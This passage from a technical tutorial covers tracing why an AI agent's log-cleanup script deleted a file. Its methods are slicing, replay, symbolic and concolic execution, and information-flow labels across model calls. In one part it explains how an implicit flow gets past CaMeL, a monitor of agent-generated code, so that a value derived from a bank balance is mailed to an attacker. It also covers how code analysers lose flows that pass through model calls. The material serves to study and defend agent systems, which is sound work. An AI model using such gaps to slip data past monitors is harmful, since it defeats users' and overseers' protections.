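If the directory holds an audit log and an ordinary log, the comparison uses 365 for the audit log and `days` for the ordinary one. The run has used both edges, so the slice for the ordinary log's deletion includes the 365-day limit, even though that limit didn't affect the deletion. Erasing a statement's old edges whenever it runs again doesn't solve the problem. Agrawal and Horgan give a program in which a later pass erases the edge that the final result depended on, so the slice contains the wrong assignment.

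Agrawal and Horgan solve this by giving every execution of a statement its own node, just as each execution has its own row in the table above. The graph therefore grows with the length of the run. A directory of 10,000 logs produces at least 20,000 steps, even if the script deletes nothing. To limit this growth, they also describe a version that reuses a node when a new execution depends on the same set of statements as an earlier one. The size of that graph depends on how many different slices arise during the run, and the cleanup script produces only a handful.

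Korel and Laski instead include every execution of a statement if any one of them belongs in the slice, along with everything those executions depend on. This guarantees that the slice can run as a program, with each loop repeating as many times as it did originally. Agrawal and Horgan object that the slice becomes needlessly large for someone who only wants to explain one value. It makes sense for an investigator to read the smaller slice and use the larger one when the slice has to run.

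### Branches that the run skipped

On a production server, line 5 never runs and the ten-day-old log survives. There is no deletion to slice from, so the nearest event is the test at line 9, which evaluates to false. Its slice is lines 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9. The slice omits line 4, so someone asking why this server kept a log that staging would have deleted can't learn from it that the script behaves differently on the two servers.

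This happens because a control dependence links a test only to statements that ran. Line 4 ran, but the only statement it controls, line 5, did not. Korel and Laski's two-instruction slice has the same gap. The second number stayed in place because the sort compared it with the first and found it larger, but the slice omits that comparison.

Security researchers have known this problem for decades as a form of implicit flow. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) retell a classic example by Fenton and show that it defeats CaMeL, a defence that runs an agent's generated code in a special interpreter and labels every value derived from a secret. In their version, a flag called `rich` starts as True, and the program sets it to False unless the customer's bank balance is above a threshold. When the balance is high, the program skips that assignment,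 so no statement influenced by the balance writes to `rich`. CaMeL therefore treats the flag as public and lets the program mail its value to an attacker. A dynamic slice for `rich` in that run would also miss the balance, because it would contain only the flag's first assignment.

Unlike a monitor such as CaMeL, which has to decide while the code is running, an investigator can go back and read the branch that the run skipped. Relevant slicing automates this. *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging*, by Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács, defines a relevant slice as a dynamic slice plus the statements that did not affect the value but could have if they had evaluated differently. To find these statements, a slicer checks each branch condition that was evaluated after a value was written and before it was used. If the other outcome could have led to a new write to the same variable,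 the slicer adds the condition and everything it depends on.

In the production run, line 2 wrote `days` and line 6 used it. Line 4 ran between them, and if it had gone the other way, line 5 would have run and also written `days`. The relevant slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. It leaves out line 5 because that line never ran, but anyone who reads line 4 will see line 5 directly below it.

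Relevant slicing gives up some precision because the slicer has no recording of the skipped branch and must analyse its text, with all the over-approximation of static slicing. If the skipped branch called an unfamiliar function, the slicer would add the test in case the call mattered. Even a correct analysis can add tests that made no difference. If line 5 set the limit to 20 days, line 4 would still enter the slice, although a ten-day-old log would be kept under either limit.

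It is unclear how often the extra statements in a relevant slice are worth having. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang et al., 2018) cites an earlier comparison of slicing methods in which none of the real faults required relevant slicing. I don't expect that result to carry over fully to agents, because people often ask why something did not happen, such as why a script skipped a backup.

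 For a short script, the simplest course is to compute both slices and mark the tests that appear only in the larger one.

Forcing a marked test the other way then shows whether it mattered. Zou and colleagues describe a tool that uses this technique, called predicate switching. The tool reruns a failing test case once for each branch decision in the original run, reversing only that decision, and reports the branches whose reversal makes the test case pass. Forcing line 4 to be true in the production run lowers the limit to seven days and deletes the log, so line 4 mattered. If line 5 set the limit to 20 days instead, the log would survive the reversal, and the investigator could set line 4 aside.

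### Deleting lines and rerunning the script

Each method so far needs a tool that understands the script's language. Binkley, Gold and colleagues, in *ORBS*, avoid this by going back to the definition of a slice as a program with statements removed. Observation-based slicing, or ORBS, removes statements, runs what is left, and checks whether the behaviour of interest has changed:

1. Add a statement that records the value of interest, run the program on the chosen inputs, and save the record.
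2. Starting from the last line, delete one line. If the program no longer builds, delete the neighbouring line as well, up to a maximum of about three lines.
3. If the program builds, run it. Keep the deletion if the record is unchanged, and otherwise restore the lines.
4. Repeat the whole pass until it deletes nothing.

The procedure works backward because a variable's uses usually come after its definition, and the definition can be deleted only after the uses. A time limit catches deletions that make the program run forever.

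Binkley and colleagues demonstrate ORBS on a Python script that calls a C program to get the local decimal and currency symbols and passes them to a Java program, which counts dots and digits. When slicing on the number of dots, ORBS removes the digit counter from the Java code, the currency symbol from the C code, and one of the two calls from the Python code. It needs neither a dependence graph nor a parser.

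For the cleanup script, the behaviour to record is which files it deletes. In the staging run, removing lines 12, 10, 7 and 2 doesn't change which files are deleted, so those lines stay out. Removing line 9 makes the script delete new.log too, so line 9 goes back in. Line 5 can't be removed alone because Python doesn't allow an empty `if`, and without lines 4 and 5 the script no longer deletes old.log, so both lines stay. The process takes about twenty short runs and leaves the same eight lines as the trace.

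Line 4 stays in the slice partly because deleting it alone leaves line 5 with an indentation that Python rejects. On staging, the script would behave identically if it set the limit to seven days unconditionally. In the C example by Binkley and colleagues, where the braces have their own lines, ORBS removes an `if` and keeps the statement inside it.

The result also depends heavily on the files present. If old.log were the only log in the directory, the script would delete it with or without the age test, so ORBS would remove line 9 and then every line that computes the cutoff. In *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* (2015), Binkley, Gold and colleagues acknowledge that observation only under-approximates the true dependences, so the result can miss some. The replay directory should therefore include files that the script ought to keep, and the inputs should include both values of `env`.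 With only staging or only production, ORBS has the same trouble with skipped branches as a trace.

Dynamic slicing also doesn't always produce the smallest possible slice. In *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas*, Laurence, Danicic and Hierons (2017) prove that a program can have several different minimal dynamic slices, and that deleting one statement at a time can miss smaller ones. They also prove that even deciding whether any statement can be deleted is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. For a script of a dozen lines, an extra statement or two in the slice does little harm.

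ORBS is most useful for Python code that runs shell commands. A Python slicer treats the `find` command from the previous section as one string. If each option of the command is on its own line, ORBS can remove `-mtime`, detect that new.log is deleted too, and determine that the option matters. But that trial deletes a file the original script would have kept. Removing lines from a script that deletes things can easily make it delete more, so ORBS must never run on the real system.

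### Replaying a script that has real effects

Korel and Laski assume that a program's input determines its path. For an agent's script, that input includes the clock, the contents of the disk and the replies of remote services. A faithful replay has to reproduce all of them while preventing any real-world effects.

The agent platform needs a snapshot of the file system from before the run, because old.log no longer exists afterwards. The snapshot must preserve modification times, because an ordinary copy gives every file today's date and the cleanup script would then delete nothing. Each trial starts from a fresh copy of the snapshot, so one trial's deletions can't affect the next.

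**Time and random numbers.** Line 6 reads the clock. In a replay three days later, a log that was five days old in the original run would be eight days old, and the script would delete it. The replay therefore has to return the recorded time and the recorded random numbers. Replacing `time.time` inside Python isn't enough if the script calls `find`, which runs in a separate process and reads the clock itself.

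**Remote services.** A stub is a stand-in that records a request and returns a prepared reply. Without one for `send_mail`, an ORBS session could email the operations team on every trial that reaches line 12. For services that return data, the stub can play back the original replies. A modified script may send a request that the original never sent, which has no recorded reply. The safest response is to stop the trial and mark it inconclusive, since an invented reply could produce a false dependence.

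The replay environment should also have no network access and no working passwords, in case a stub is missing. Before changing anything, the investigator should run the original script there twice and confirm that both runs delete the same files as the real run did. `glob.glob` returns files in no fixed order, so the comparison should ignore the order of deletions.

### What tracing costs

Recording every read and write in a large program takes a lot of time and memory. *Dynamic Slicing by On-demand Re-execution* (Postolski, Braberman and colleagues, 2022) replaces the full recording with several reruns that each record less. Static analysis first lists the statements that might have supplied a value to the slice. The tool then reruns the program, records only those statements, adds to the slice the ones that did supply a value, and repeats until it finds no more. On the cleanup script, the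 first rerun would confirm lines 6 and 8, the second would confirm lines 3 and 5 and reject line 2, and the third would confirm line 1. Lines 4 and 9 enter the slice through control dependences.

On a benchmark of classic algorithms in Java, this method was on average 124 times faster than an existing tool that records everything once. For 50 slices from the tests of Antlr4, a widely used parser generator, it took a little over 8 minutes, compared with 70 for the existing tool. On a performance test with 3 GB of traces, the existing tool ran out of memory after 15 minutes, while the new method finished in 5 minutes. The gains were largest for small slices of long runs. However, the method has to repeat the run exactly, so a script with real effects needs the full replay environment.

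*Focused Dynamic Slicing for Large Applications using an Abstract Memory-Model* (Soifer, Garbervetsky and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that saves effort by recording only which statements ran, without memory addresses, and working out from the source code what each one read and wrote. The tool can also leave libraries out of the recording and assume that an unrecorded call may have read or changed anything it could reach. It sliced test results from large parts of PowerShell and Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, in a few minutes at most.

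An agent's script is usually far shorter than these programs, but most of its work happens inside library calls, so how unrecorded code is handled matters more than how fast the slicer runs. Dynamic slicers therefore need data-flow summaries of library calls as much as static slicers do.

### Whether dynamic slices help find faults

Zou and colleagues tested eleven fault-finding techniques on 357 real faults in Java projects averaging 138,000 lines. Dynamic slicing took about 80 seconds per fault and, used alone, placed a faulty statement among its top ten suggestions for 20% to 24% of the faults. Techniques that compare which statements run in passing and failing tests did so for about 44%. When Zou and colleagues combined all the techniques, the first suggestion was right for 72 faults. Without slicing, this fell to 58, so slicing contributed information that the other techniques lacked.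 The higher score of the test-based techniques also matters less for agents, because a script that has run once has no collection of passing and failing tests to compare.

*CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies dynamic slicing to automatic repair. It gives a language model a dynamic slice of the faulty program and a static slice of the failed test, then asks for a fix. In one case, a text-search function searched a buffer's full capacity instead of just the part in use, so it found text that the program had already removed. The slice put the statement that shrank the buffer's contents next to the failing test, and the model corrected the search limit.

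With the model DeepSeek-V3, CausalRepair correctly fixed 313 faults from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java faults. Without the dynamic slices, it fixed 230, a drop of 26.5%. Slicing took about two and a half minutes per fault. In this comparison, Wu and colleagues told the system which code was faulty, so the result is stronger evidence that slices help a model understand and repair a fault than that they help it locate one. When an automatic tool supplied the suspected location, CausalRepair fixed 232 faults. Wu and colleagues did not report a result without slices for that setting.

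### Checking a slice

An investigator can check any slice in the replay environment, first by running it alone and comparing its effect with that of the original run. Lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11, with the necessary imports, should delete old.log and keep new.log. A slice that includes only some executions of a repeated statement may treat other files differently from the original, so in that case only the deletion under investigation has to match.

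The second check is to change the statements outside the slice, here lines 2, 7, 10 and 12, and confirm that the effect stays the same. The investigator can set the limit in line 2 to 90 days, start the byte count at 1,000, or send the mail elsewhere, and the script should still delete old.log. The changes must not cause errors that stop the script early.

Both checks are necessary. Suppose a language model had proposed a slice without line 4, so that the script always sets the limit to seven days. When run alone on staging, this slice deletes old.log and passes the first check. The second check exposes the omission because line 4 is among the statements it changes. Replacing "staging" with "production" there makes the test false, so the limit stays at 30 days and old.log survives.

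The second check can also catch a branch that the run skipped, if the change reverses the test. In the production run, replacing "staging" with "development" in line 4 leaves the test false and has no effect, so a slice without line 4 would pass. Replacing "staging" with "production" reverses the outcome at line 9. The investigator should therefore force both outcomes of every test outside the slice instead of relying on an arbitrary edit.

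## Finding the inputs and conditions that change the effect: symbolic and concolic execution

Forcing one branch the other way in a replay shows how that change affects one run. An investigator usually wants to know more, such as which settings would have kept the ten-day-old log from being deleted and which logs the same script could delete on another server. Symbolic execution can answer such questions because a single pass through the script covers every input that follows the same path.

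### Running the script on symbols

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, placed the method between testing, which checks a few sample inputs, and formal proof, which covers all inputs but needs an exact specification. King defined it for a small language with whole numbers, assignments, jumps and if-statements. Each input becomes a symbol, and variables hold formulas over those symbols. The state of an execution consists of:

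- the value of each variable, as a formula
- the statement that runs next
- the *path condition*, which is the constraint on the inputs under which the program follows this particular path. It starts as "true".

At an assignment, the engine (the program that performs the symbolic execution) computes the right-hand side as a formula and stores it. At a branch, it turns the test into a formula q and checks q against the path condition pc. If pc implies q, every input on this path passes the test, so execution continues into the true branch. If pc implies that q is false, execution continues into the false branch. If pc implies neither, both outcomes are possible and the execution forks into two copies, one with pc ∧ q as its path condition and the other with pc ∧ ¬q.

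For the cleanup script, let e be the environment in retention.json, d the configured number of days, and a the age in whole days of a single log in the directory. Line 2 sets `days` to d. At line 4 the path condition is still "true", which doesn't settle whether e is "staging", so the execution forks. In the staging copy, line 5 sets `days` to 7. In the other copy, `days` remains d. The comparison at line 9 therefore amounts to a > 7 in the staging copy and a > d in the other, and each copy forks again:

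| Path condition | Effect on the log |
|---|---|
| e = staging and a > 7 | deleted |
| e = staging and a ≤ 7 | kept |
| e ≠ staging and a > d | deleted |
| e ≠ staging and a ≤ d | kept |

If a later line tested the environment again, for example to choose the mail's subject line, the engine would not fork there, because each path condition already determines the result of the test.

King points out that each finished path has at least one real input that leads down it, because the engine never enters a branch that no input can reach. King also notes that no input satisfies two path conditions at once. Replacing the symbols in the result with numbers gives the same answer as running the program on those numbers. An investigator can therefore treat the four rows as a complete description of what the script does to one log, as long as the symbols stand for everything that affects the outcome.

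The comparisons at each branch need a *constraint solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist. King conceded that this theorem proving is impossible to automate in general, even for modest languages. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, credit modern solvers such as Z3 and STP with making the method practical, though solvers can still fail on some formulas, such as those that multiply unknowns together. The cleanup script compares only numbers and one short string, which a solver can handle easily.

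### Which inputs would have saved the log

Joining the two rows that end in a deletion gives one formula:

$$\mathrm{del}(e,d,a) = (e = \text{staging} \land a > 7) \lor (e \neq \text{staging} \land a > d)$$

In the recorded run, e was "staging", d was 30 and a was 10. To find out what would have kept the log, the investigator fixes some of these values, leaves the others free, and has the solver look for a case where del is false. With only e free, the solver can return any environment other than "staging", such as "production". With only d free, it finds no solution, so the script would have deleted this log on staging whatever number retention.json had contained.

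The solver's result shows that a different number would not have sent the script down another path. The dynamic slice had already left out line 2, which reads the number, but it couldn't show this because a trace covers only a single run.

Constants in the code can also become symbols. If k replaces the 7 in line 5, the ten-day-old log is kept exactly when k is at least 10.

### A safeguard that the script lacks

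The user had asked for logs older than 30 days to be deleted. To look for violations of that request, the investigator can give the solver del(e, d, a) together with a ≤ 30. One solution is e = staging and a = 8, which follows from the staging rule. Another is e = production, d = 5 and a = 6, which means that the script deletes a six-day-old log on a production server whose retention.json sets a five-day limit. This happens because no line compares the configured limit with the 30 days in the request.

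A slice cannot show a missing check, because it contains only statements that exist. Someone reading the slice might notice the omission, but nothing in the slicer's output points to it. The solver can find it because the investigator has written the requirement as a formula, and the result is only as reliable as that formula. If the staging rule is legitimate, adding the constraint e ≠ staging removes the first solution and leaves the production case.

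Narrowing the search to a = 0 reveals a worse case, in which e = production and d = −1. The cutoff then lies in the future, so the script deletes every log, including any that the server has just written to.

A possible repair goes directly after line 2:

```
if days < 30:
    sys.exit("retention limit too short")
```

Every path that gets past this check has d ≥ 30 in its path condition. A deletion outside staging then requires a > d, which contradicts a ≤ 30, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This result is stronger evidence than a hundred successful test runs because it covers every whole-number limit and every age.

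A solution shows what the script would do with certain inputs, but those inputs may never occur. King's system, EFFIGY, let its user type in an assumption at a branch and added it to the path condition. An investigator can add known facts in the same way. If another program rejects any limit under 14 days, adding d ≥ 14 rules out the negative number and the five-day limit, but leaves cases such as d = 14 and a = 15.

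### Concolic execution

An engine like King's needs its own interpreter for every operation in the language. *Concolic execution* avoids much of that work by using an ordinary run on concrete inputs to guide the symbolic one. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes a loop that does this. The tool runs the program and records the condition behind each branch taken, in terms of the inputs. It then negates the last condition whose other outcome it hasn't yet tried, uses the solver to find matching inputs, and runs the program again.

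Starting from the recorded run of the cleanup script, the search could go like this:

| Run | e | d | a | Conditions recorded | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | staging | 30 | 10 | e = staging, a > 7 | deleted |
| 2 | staging | 30 | 7 | e = staging, a ≤ 7 | kept |
| 3 | production | 30 | 7 | e ≠ staging, a ≤ d | kept |
| 4 | production | 6 | 7 | e ≠ staging, a > d | deleted |

After run 1, the tool keeps e = staging and negates a > 7, and the solver returns a = 7. Run 2 covers the remaining outcome of the age test on staging, so the tool goes back to the environment test, negates it, and drops the condition that followed. The solver returns "production", and inputs not in the new constraint keep their old values. Run 3 reaches line 9 with the configured limit and records a ≤ d. The tool negates that condition, and in run 4 a production server deletes a seven-day-old log. The search ends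 because the runs have now covered both outcomes of every branch.

Random testing would almost never reach line 5, because a random string is very unlikely to be "staging". Godefroid and colleagues measured this effect on a small air-conditioner control program that fails only if it receives message 3 and then message 0. With random 32-bit messages, the chance of that pair is one in 2⁶⁴. Their directed search found the failure in seven runs and under a second, while random search had found nothing after hours.

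If a condition is too hard for the solver, such as one that multiplies two inputs, DART substitutes the value from the current run and turns off a flag to record that the search may be incomplete. Godefroid and colleagues prove that any failure DART reports is real. If the search ends with no failure and all its flags still on, it has exercised every path and no input can cause a failure. In all other cases, the search continues until someone stops it.

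*CUTE*, by Sen, Marinov and Agha, introduced the word "concolic" and extended the method to inputs that are linked data structures. CUTE starts with the smallest possible structure and enlarges it when a condition requires it. The paper's example function takes a number x and a list, and fails only if x is positive, the list has a first cell, that cell holds 2x + 1, and the cell points back to itself. The first run uses x = 236 and an empty list. The second adds a cell, the third sets x to 1 and the cell's value to 3, and the fourth makes the cell point to itself, which triggers the failure. A tool for file-handling scripts could build up a log directory the same way, starting with no files and adding one whenever a branch requires it.

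Someone must also decide which values count as inputs. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2018) describes engines that give a symbol to every value the program's text can't determine, including the results of system calls that read data. DART treats the results of external functions as inputs, but it runs library functions as ordinary code. For the cleanup script, the tool has to treat `os.path.getmtime` as external. If it just ran the function on the replay directory, the log's age would always be 10, the test at line 9 would contain no symbol on staging, and the search would never try a younger log.

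### What a replay can check

A solver's answer comes from a description of the script, and that description may be wrong. When the answer is a set of inputs, the investigator can easily check it by running the original script on them. Here, the investigator writes a retention.json with production and five days, puts a six-day-old log in the replay environment, and runs the script. If the script deletes the log, the answer is correct however the engine arrived at it; otherwise, the investigator discards the answer.

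When the solver reports that no such input exists, the result can't be checked by running the script, because there is no input to run it on. If the engine wrongly assumed that the configured limit is always at least 30, for example, it would report that the script never deletes a recent log on production, and no replay would expose the mistake. DART's guarantees have the same asymmetry. Any failure it reports is real, but a search that finds no failures rules them out only if it finished without substituting a concrete value.

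Two quick checks catch some of these errors. The first is to compare the formula with the recorded run, which rules out any formula under which the script keeps a ten-day-old log on staging. The second is to run the script on random inputs and compare each result with the formula's. The random inputs could still miss the path that the engine missed.

### KLEE and models of the operating system

DART restarts the program for every path. KLEE, an engine for C programs that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented in 2008, keeps many unfinished paths in memory and switches between them. It writes out a set of concrete inputs for each path it completes.

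When a tool explores several paths through a program at once, their effects can conflict. For example, one path through the cleanup script deletes the log and another keeps it, but both use the same disk. KLEE therefore replaces many operating-system calls with *models*, code that imitates the call and gives each path its own version of the files. In 2008, the tests that KLEE generated for the 89 programs of GNU Coreutils, a standard set of Unix file and text commands, covered more than 90% of the lines on average. Researchers still build new tools on KLEE and use it as the standard for comparison.

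A model can leave out something that matters. Bailey and Nicholas list environment modelling among the core difficulties of symbolic execution, and say that the remedies often take domain knowledge or a lot of manual work. For the cleanup script, a simple model might represent the directory as a list of names with ages. A real directory can also contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another. If a link named app.log points to a file that no longer exists, `glob.glob` still lists it, but `os.path.getmtime` raises an error. The script then stops without sending the mail, and may already have deleted some logs. An engine can't find this failure if its model doesn't include links.

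### The number of paths

With n log files, line 4 doubles the number of paths and line 9 doubles it again for each file, which gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ paths. Twenty files give 2,097,152 paths. If the number of files is unknown, the tree of paths is infinite.

The number of paths also grows quickly in measurements on real programs. When Godefroid and colleagues used DART to test an authentication protocol against a realistic attacker, it needed 5 runs to cover sequences of one message, 85 for two messages and 6,260 for three. With four messages, it found an attack after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran KLEE on short C programs and got 180 paths from one with 13 lines and 1,002 from another with 15. Godefroid acknowledges in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing every feasible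 path does not scale to large, realistic programs.

The usual remedies differ in what they give up:

| Remedy | Applied to the cleanup script | Can it miss behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Stop after three logs | Yes, anything that needs a fourth log |
| Merging | After line 5, join both copies into one where `days` is 7 on staging and d elsewhere | No, if the joined formula is exact |
| Summaries | Analyse the loop body once and reuse the result for every log | Only if the summary leaves something out |
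| Concrete values | Fix d at 30 | Yes, whatever happens with other limits |

Merging leaves the engine with fewer paths to explore but gives the solver longer formulas to handle. After twenty merged passes through the loop, for example, `freed` is a sum of twenty terms, each of which depends on a condition.

A bound of one log misses none of the deletion behavior, because the script decides whether to delete each log using only that log's age and the limit. The four paths for a single log therefore cover every log. One log would not be enough if the model wrote a rule such as "always keep the five newest logs", which has no visible effect until the directory holds a sixth. Before trusting a bound, an investigator should check the loop for counters, sorting and early exits. Slicing the script first reduces the number of paths only if it removes branches, and the lines removed here (7, 10 and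 12) contain none.

### Strings, types and Python engines

How much work the engine does also depends on where symbols are introduced. If every character of retention.json is a symbol, the engine has to execute Python's JSON parser symbolically, and the parser branches on almost every character. Letting the parser finish and then replacing `cfg["days"]` and `cfg["env"]` with symbols is much easier, but the analysis then ignores files that are empty or malformed.

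Python adds uncertainty about types. Suppose someone had written the limit in quotation marks, as "30". On production, line 6 would try to subtract text from a number, and the script would stop without deleting anything or sending the mail. The error wouldn't occur on staging, because line 5 overwrites the text with 7. An engine that treats d as a whole number can't find this difference.

The available tools for Python are weak. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, the language has no well-recognized symbolic execution tool. Researchers have used two, PyExSMT and CrossHair. PyExSMT is deprecated, can't handle external function calls, classes or exceptions, and only partly supports lists and dictionaries. CrossHair, which independent developers maintain, requires a declared type for every argument of the function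 it examines, and treats types it can't handle as whole numbers or strings. The cleanup script declares no types, keeps its settings in a dictionary and makes an external call on most of its lines.

For a short script, a practical way around this is to copy the decision into a small function with declared types that takes the environment, the limit and the age and returns whether to delete. An engine such as CrossHair can analyze that function, or the investigator can write the formula by hand and give it to Z3. Either way, a person may have made a mistake translating part of the script, so the checks against the recorded run and random inputs become more important.

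### Engines that get help from language models

Several recent tools give a language model the parts of the job that solvers do badly. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, present Gordian, which is built on KLEE. When KLEE gets stuck, Gordian has a model write *ghost code*, extra code that helps the solver without becoming part of the program under test. It comes in three kinds:

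- an inverse, which works backward from the result of a difficult calculation to inputs that could have produced it
- a surrogate, which stands in for a difficult fragment or library call and is simpler for the solver
- a set of typical shapes for a linked data structure, so that the engine needn't consider every possible arrangement of pointers

In one example, a program computes (x² + 6) mod 97 and continues only if the result is 42 and x is greater than 20. The model writes a function that tries the possible values of x and returns 6 and 91. The requirement that x be greater than 20 rules out 6, which leaves 91.

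When no exact inverse exists, Gordian alternates between estimating an input and computing its actual outputs. In another example, it must find a number x of at least 2 whose sine and cosine have opposite signs. The solver first proposes a sine of 10 and a cosine of −1, which no number has. The approximate inverse returns the closest match, about 1.67, which is below 2. Gordian then moves to the nearest permitted value, 2.0, computes its sine and cosine, and finds that their signs differ.

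Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 small programs, each with a hidden branch designed to defeat symbolic execution. Gordian reached 45 to 50 of the branches, depending on the language model. The best KLEE configuration reached 21, and ConcoLLMic, a tool that uses a language model in place of a solver, reached 33 to 35. On four programs that read structured input such as XML and JSON, Gordian covered 48% to 56% of the lines, compared with 26% for the best KLEE configuration.

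The individual pieces of ghost code are much less dependable than these totals suggest. In a sample of 100 attempts at writing an inverse, 45 led to the target branch and 37 produced defective code. Gordian replays every input on the original program, so defective ghost code can't lead to a false answer, but it can cause Gordian to miss a true one. Bouras and Mechtaev say that when Gordian reports a path as unsatisfiable, it has only failed to find an input within its budget, and the path may still be possible. An investigator can therefore use Gordian's method to look for dangerous inputs, but not to show that a safeguard works. Bouras and Mechtaev also expect the method to help less with programs that are difficult because of how they interact with their environment, which describes most scripts that agents write.

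Cottontail uses a language model inside a concolic engine to produce inputs that follow a grammar, such as valid JSON. In the comparison by Bouras and Mechtaev, it covered 27% to 32% of the lines in the four structured-input programs, slightly more than KLEE. Cottontail did well on a YAML parser but poorly on an XML parser, where inputs needed the right meaning as well as the right form to get further. Retention.json is a simple structured input, and an engine that can generate valid variants of it would avoid the trouble with the JSON parser.

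*NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) divides the paths of a Java program between a solver, Z3, and language models. If a path depends only on numbers, Z3 solves it. If it depends on objects, library calls or complex strings, one model proposes inputs and another checks them by tracing the code. About 81% of the paths in the paper's 14 projects were of the second kind. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, NeuroTestGen's tests covered 88.9% of branches, compared with 87.2% for an earlier tool that passes uncovered paths to the model without first solving them. With the older and weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 70.9% and 65.2%, so a solver's guidance seems to matter less as models improve.

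NeuroTestGen's solver skips the bodies of loops to keep the formulas manageable. In the cleanup script, the age test and the deletion are both inside a loop, so skipping its body would leave out the conditions the investigator needs.

### Language models without an engine

A model might also read the script and work out the inputs on its own. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models complete execution paths through Python programs and asked for an input that would make the program follow each path. The 509 paths came from solutions to programming puzzles and contained 103 branches on average. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6% of them. Reasoning models stayed above 60% on paths of 10 to 50 branches, but accuracy on longer paths was mostly below 40% for every model.

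Those paths came with notes on which way each branch went and how many times each loop repeated. Without the notes, every model's score fell below 25%. The paths also came from actual runs, so a suitable input always existed. In a separate test with impossible paths, Wang and colleagues found that models could tell them from possible ones to some extent, and that long reasoning sometimes led a model to the wrong answer.

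Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o on KLEE's output for 80 C programs and tested it on 20 more. KLEE produces one output file of each type for every path, and the model predicted the right number of files for only four programs. For the program with 1,002 paths, it predicted 12. It also found the path with the most conditions in only four programs.

Much stronger models have since replaced all the models in both studies, and a current model would very likely list the four paths of the cleanup script easily. If the model's answer is a production server with a five-day limit, replaying the script under those conditions can confirm the danger in seconds, but if its answer is that the script is safe, the investigator still needs a solver to establish that.

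### Comparing two generated scripts

An agent that receives the same prompt twice may write two different scripts, and symbolic execution can test whether they behave alike. The engine runs both on the same symbols, and the solver then looks for an input where one script deletes the log and the other keeps it:

$$\mathrm{del}_1(e,d,a) \neq \mathrm{del}_2(e,d,a)$$

Suppose that on a second attempt the model wrote `days = min(days, 7)` at line 5. With the recorded settings, both versions use a limit of seven days on staging and delete the same logs, so running them on that input shows no difference. The solver finds a difference at e = staging, d = 5 and a = 6. The new version deletes this log because it uses the shorter configured limit, and the original keeps it. If the model had instead changed `>` to `>=` at line 9, the scripts would differ only for a log whose age exactly equals the limit,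 which a solver finds easily but random tests would seldom produce.

If the formula has no solution, the scripts delete the same logs for every input that the symbols cover. They may still differ in other ways. For example, a version without line 12 deletes the same logs but never sends the mail, so the investigator has to decide which effects to compare. The number of path pairs can grow quickly. With one log there are sixteen pairs, although many are impossible because both scripts receive the same environment. With twenty logs, there are too many pairs to compare without merging or summaries.

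The same comparison works on a script and its proposed repair. The check added after line 2 was supposed to change the script's behavior on production but not on staging. But with e = staging, the solver finds a difference at d = 5 and a = 8. With these inputs, the original ignores the configured limit and deletes the log, while the repaired script reads the limit of 5 and stops without deleting anything. Moving the check into an `else` branch of the test at line 4 removes the difference.

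## Following influence across an agent's steps and through calls to a model

Slicing and symbolic execution both rely on rules in a program's code, but a call to a language model comes with no such rules. Some scripts call a model while they run, and the agent loop calls one before every new script. Tracing an effect backward therefore eventually leads to a model call, where no code shows which parts of the input text affected the output.

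### Where the slice stops

Suppose the cleanup script asked a model for the retention period. These lines replace lines 4 and 5:

```
style = open("style.md").read()
note = open("runbook.md").read()
answer = ask_model(f"{style}\n{note}\n"
                   f"How many days does {cfg['env']} keep logs? "
                   "Reply with a number.")
days = int(answer)
```

The model replies "7", and the script deletes the ten-day-old log as before. A backward slice from the deletion goes through `cutoff`, `days` and `answer` to the model call. The style guide, the runbook and the name of the environment all went into the prompt, and the slicer can't determine which of them affected the reply.

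Someone can write a data-flow summary for a library function such as `os.path.getmtime` by reading its source code. This doesn't work for a call to a model, because the code that runs the model performs the same arithmetic on every prompt, whatever the words mean.

The same gap exists between the steps of an agent's run. The agent's records show that each prompt contained the output of every earlier step, but not which parts of that output the model used.

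### Assuming that every input matters, or that none does

Without a summary, an analysis has two simple options. The cautious one is to assume that every input reaches the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) does this in FIDES, a system that labels data by its source and blocks forbidden uses. FIDES gives a model's response the labels of every message and tool description in the prompt. The paper calls this approach sound but possibly too conservative.

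In the example, the cautious assumption adds the style guide and the line that loads it to the slice for the deletion. The problem is much worse in a long run, because every file the agent has read becomes a possible cause of everything it does afterwards.

Security researchers call this spreading *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated agent systems of different sizes and layouts to see how far good design could contain it. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but none fully prevented the loss. Ordinary programs also have label creep, much of it from implicit flows. In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019), an analysis that ignored influence through branches had on average 45.4% less label creep than one that followed it.

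The opposite assumption is that no influence passes through the call. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used code analysers CodeQL and Semgrep lose any flow that passes through a model. The slice for the deletion would then end at `answer` and omit the runbook that supplied the seven-day limit.

Costa and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that can safely narrow the cautious answer. It estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The excluded messages can't have influenced the new response directly, because the model never received them. This works for an agent that has yet to act, but an investigator has to explain the response the agent used.

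### PRISM's labels for prompt placeholders

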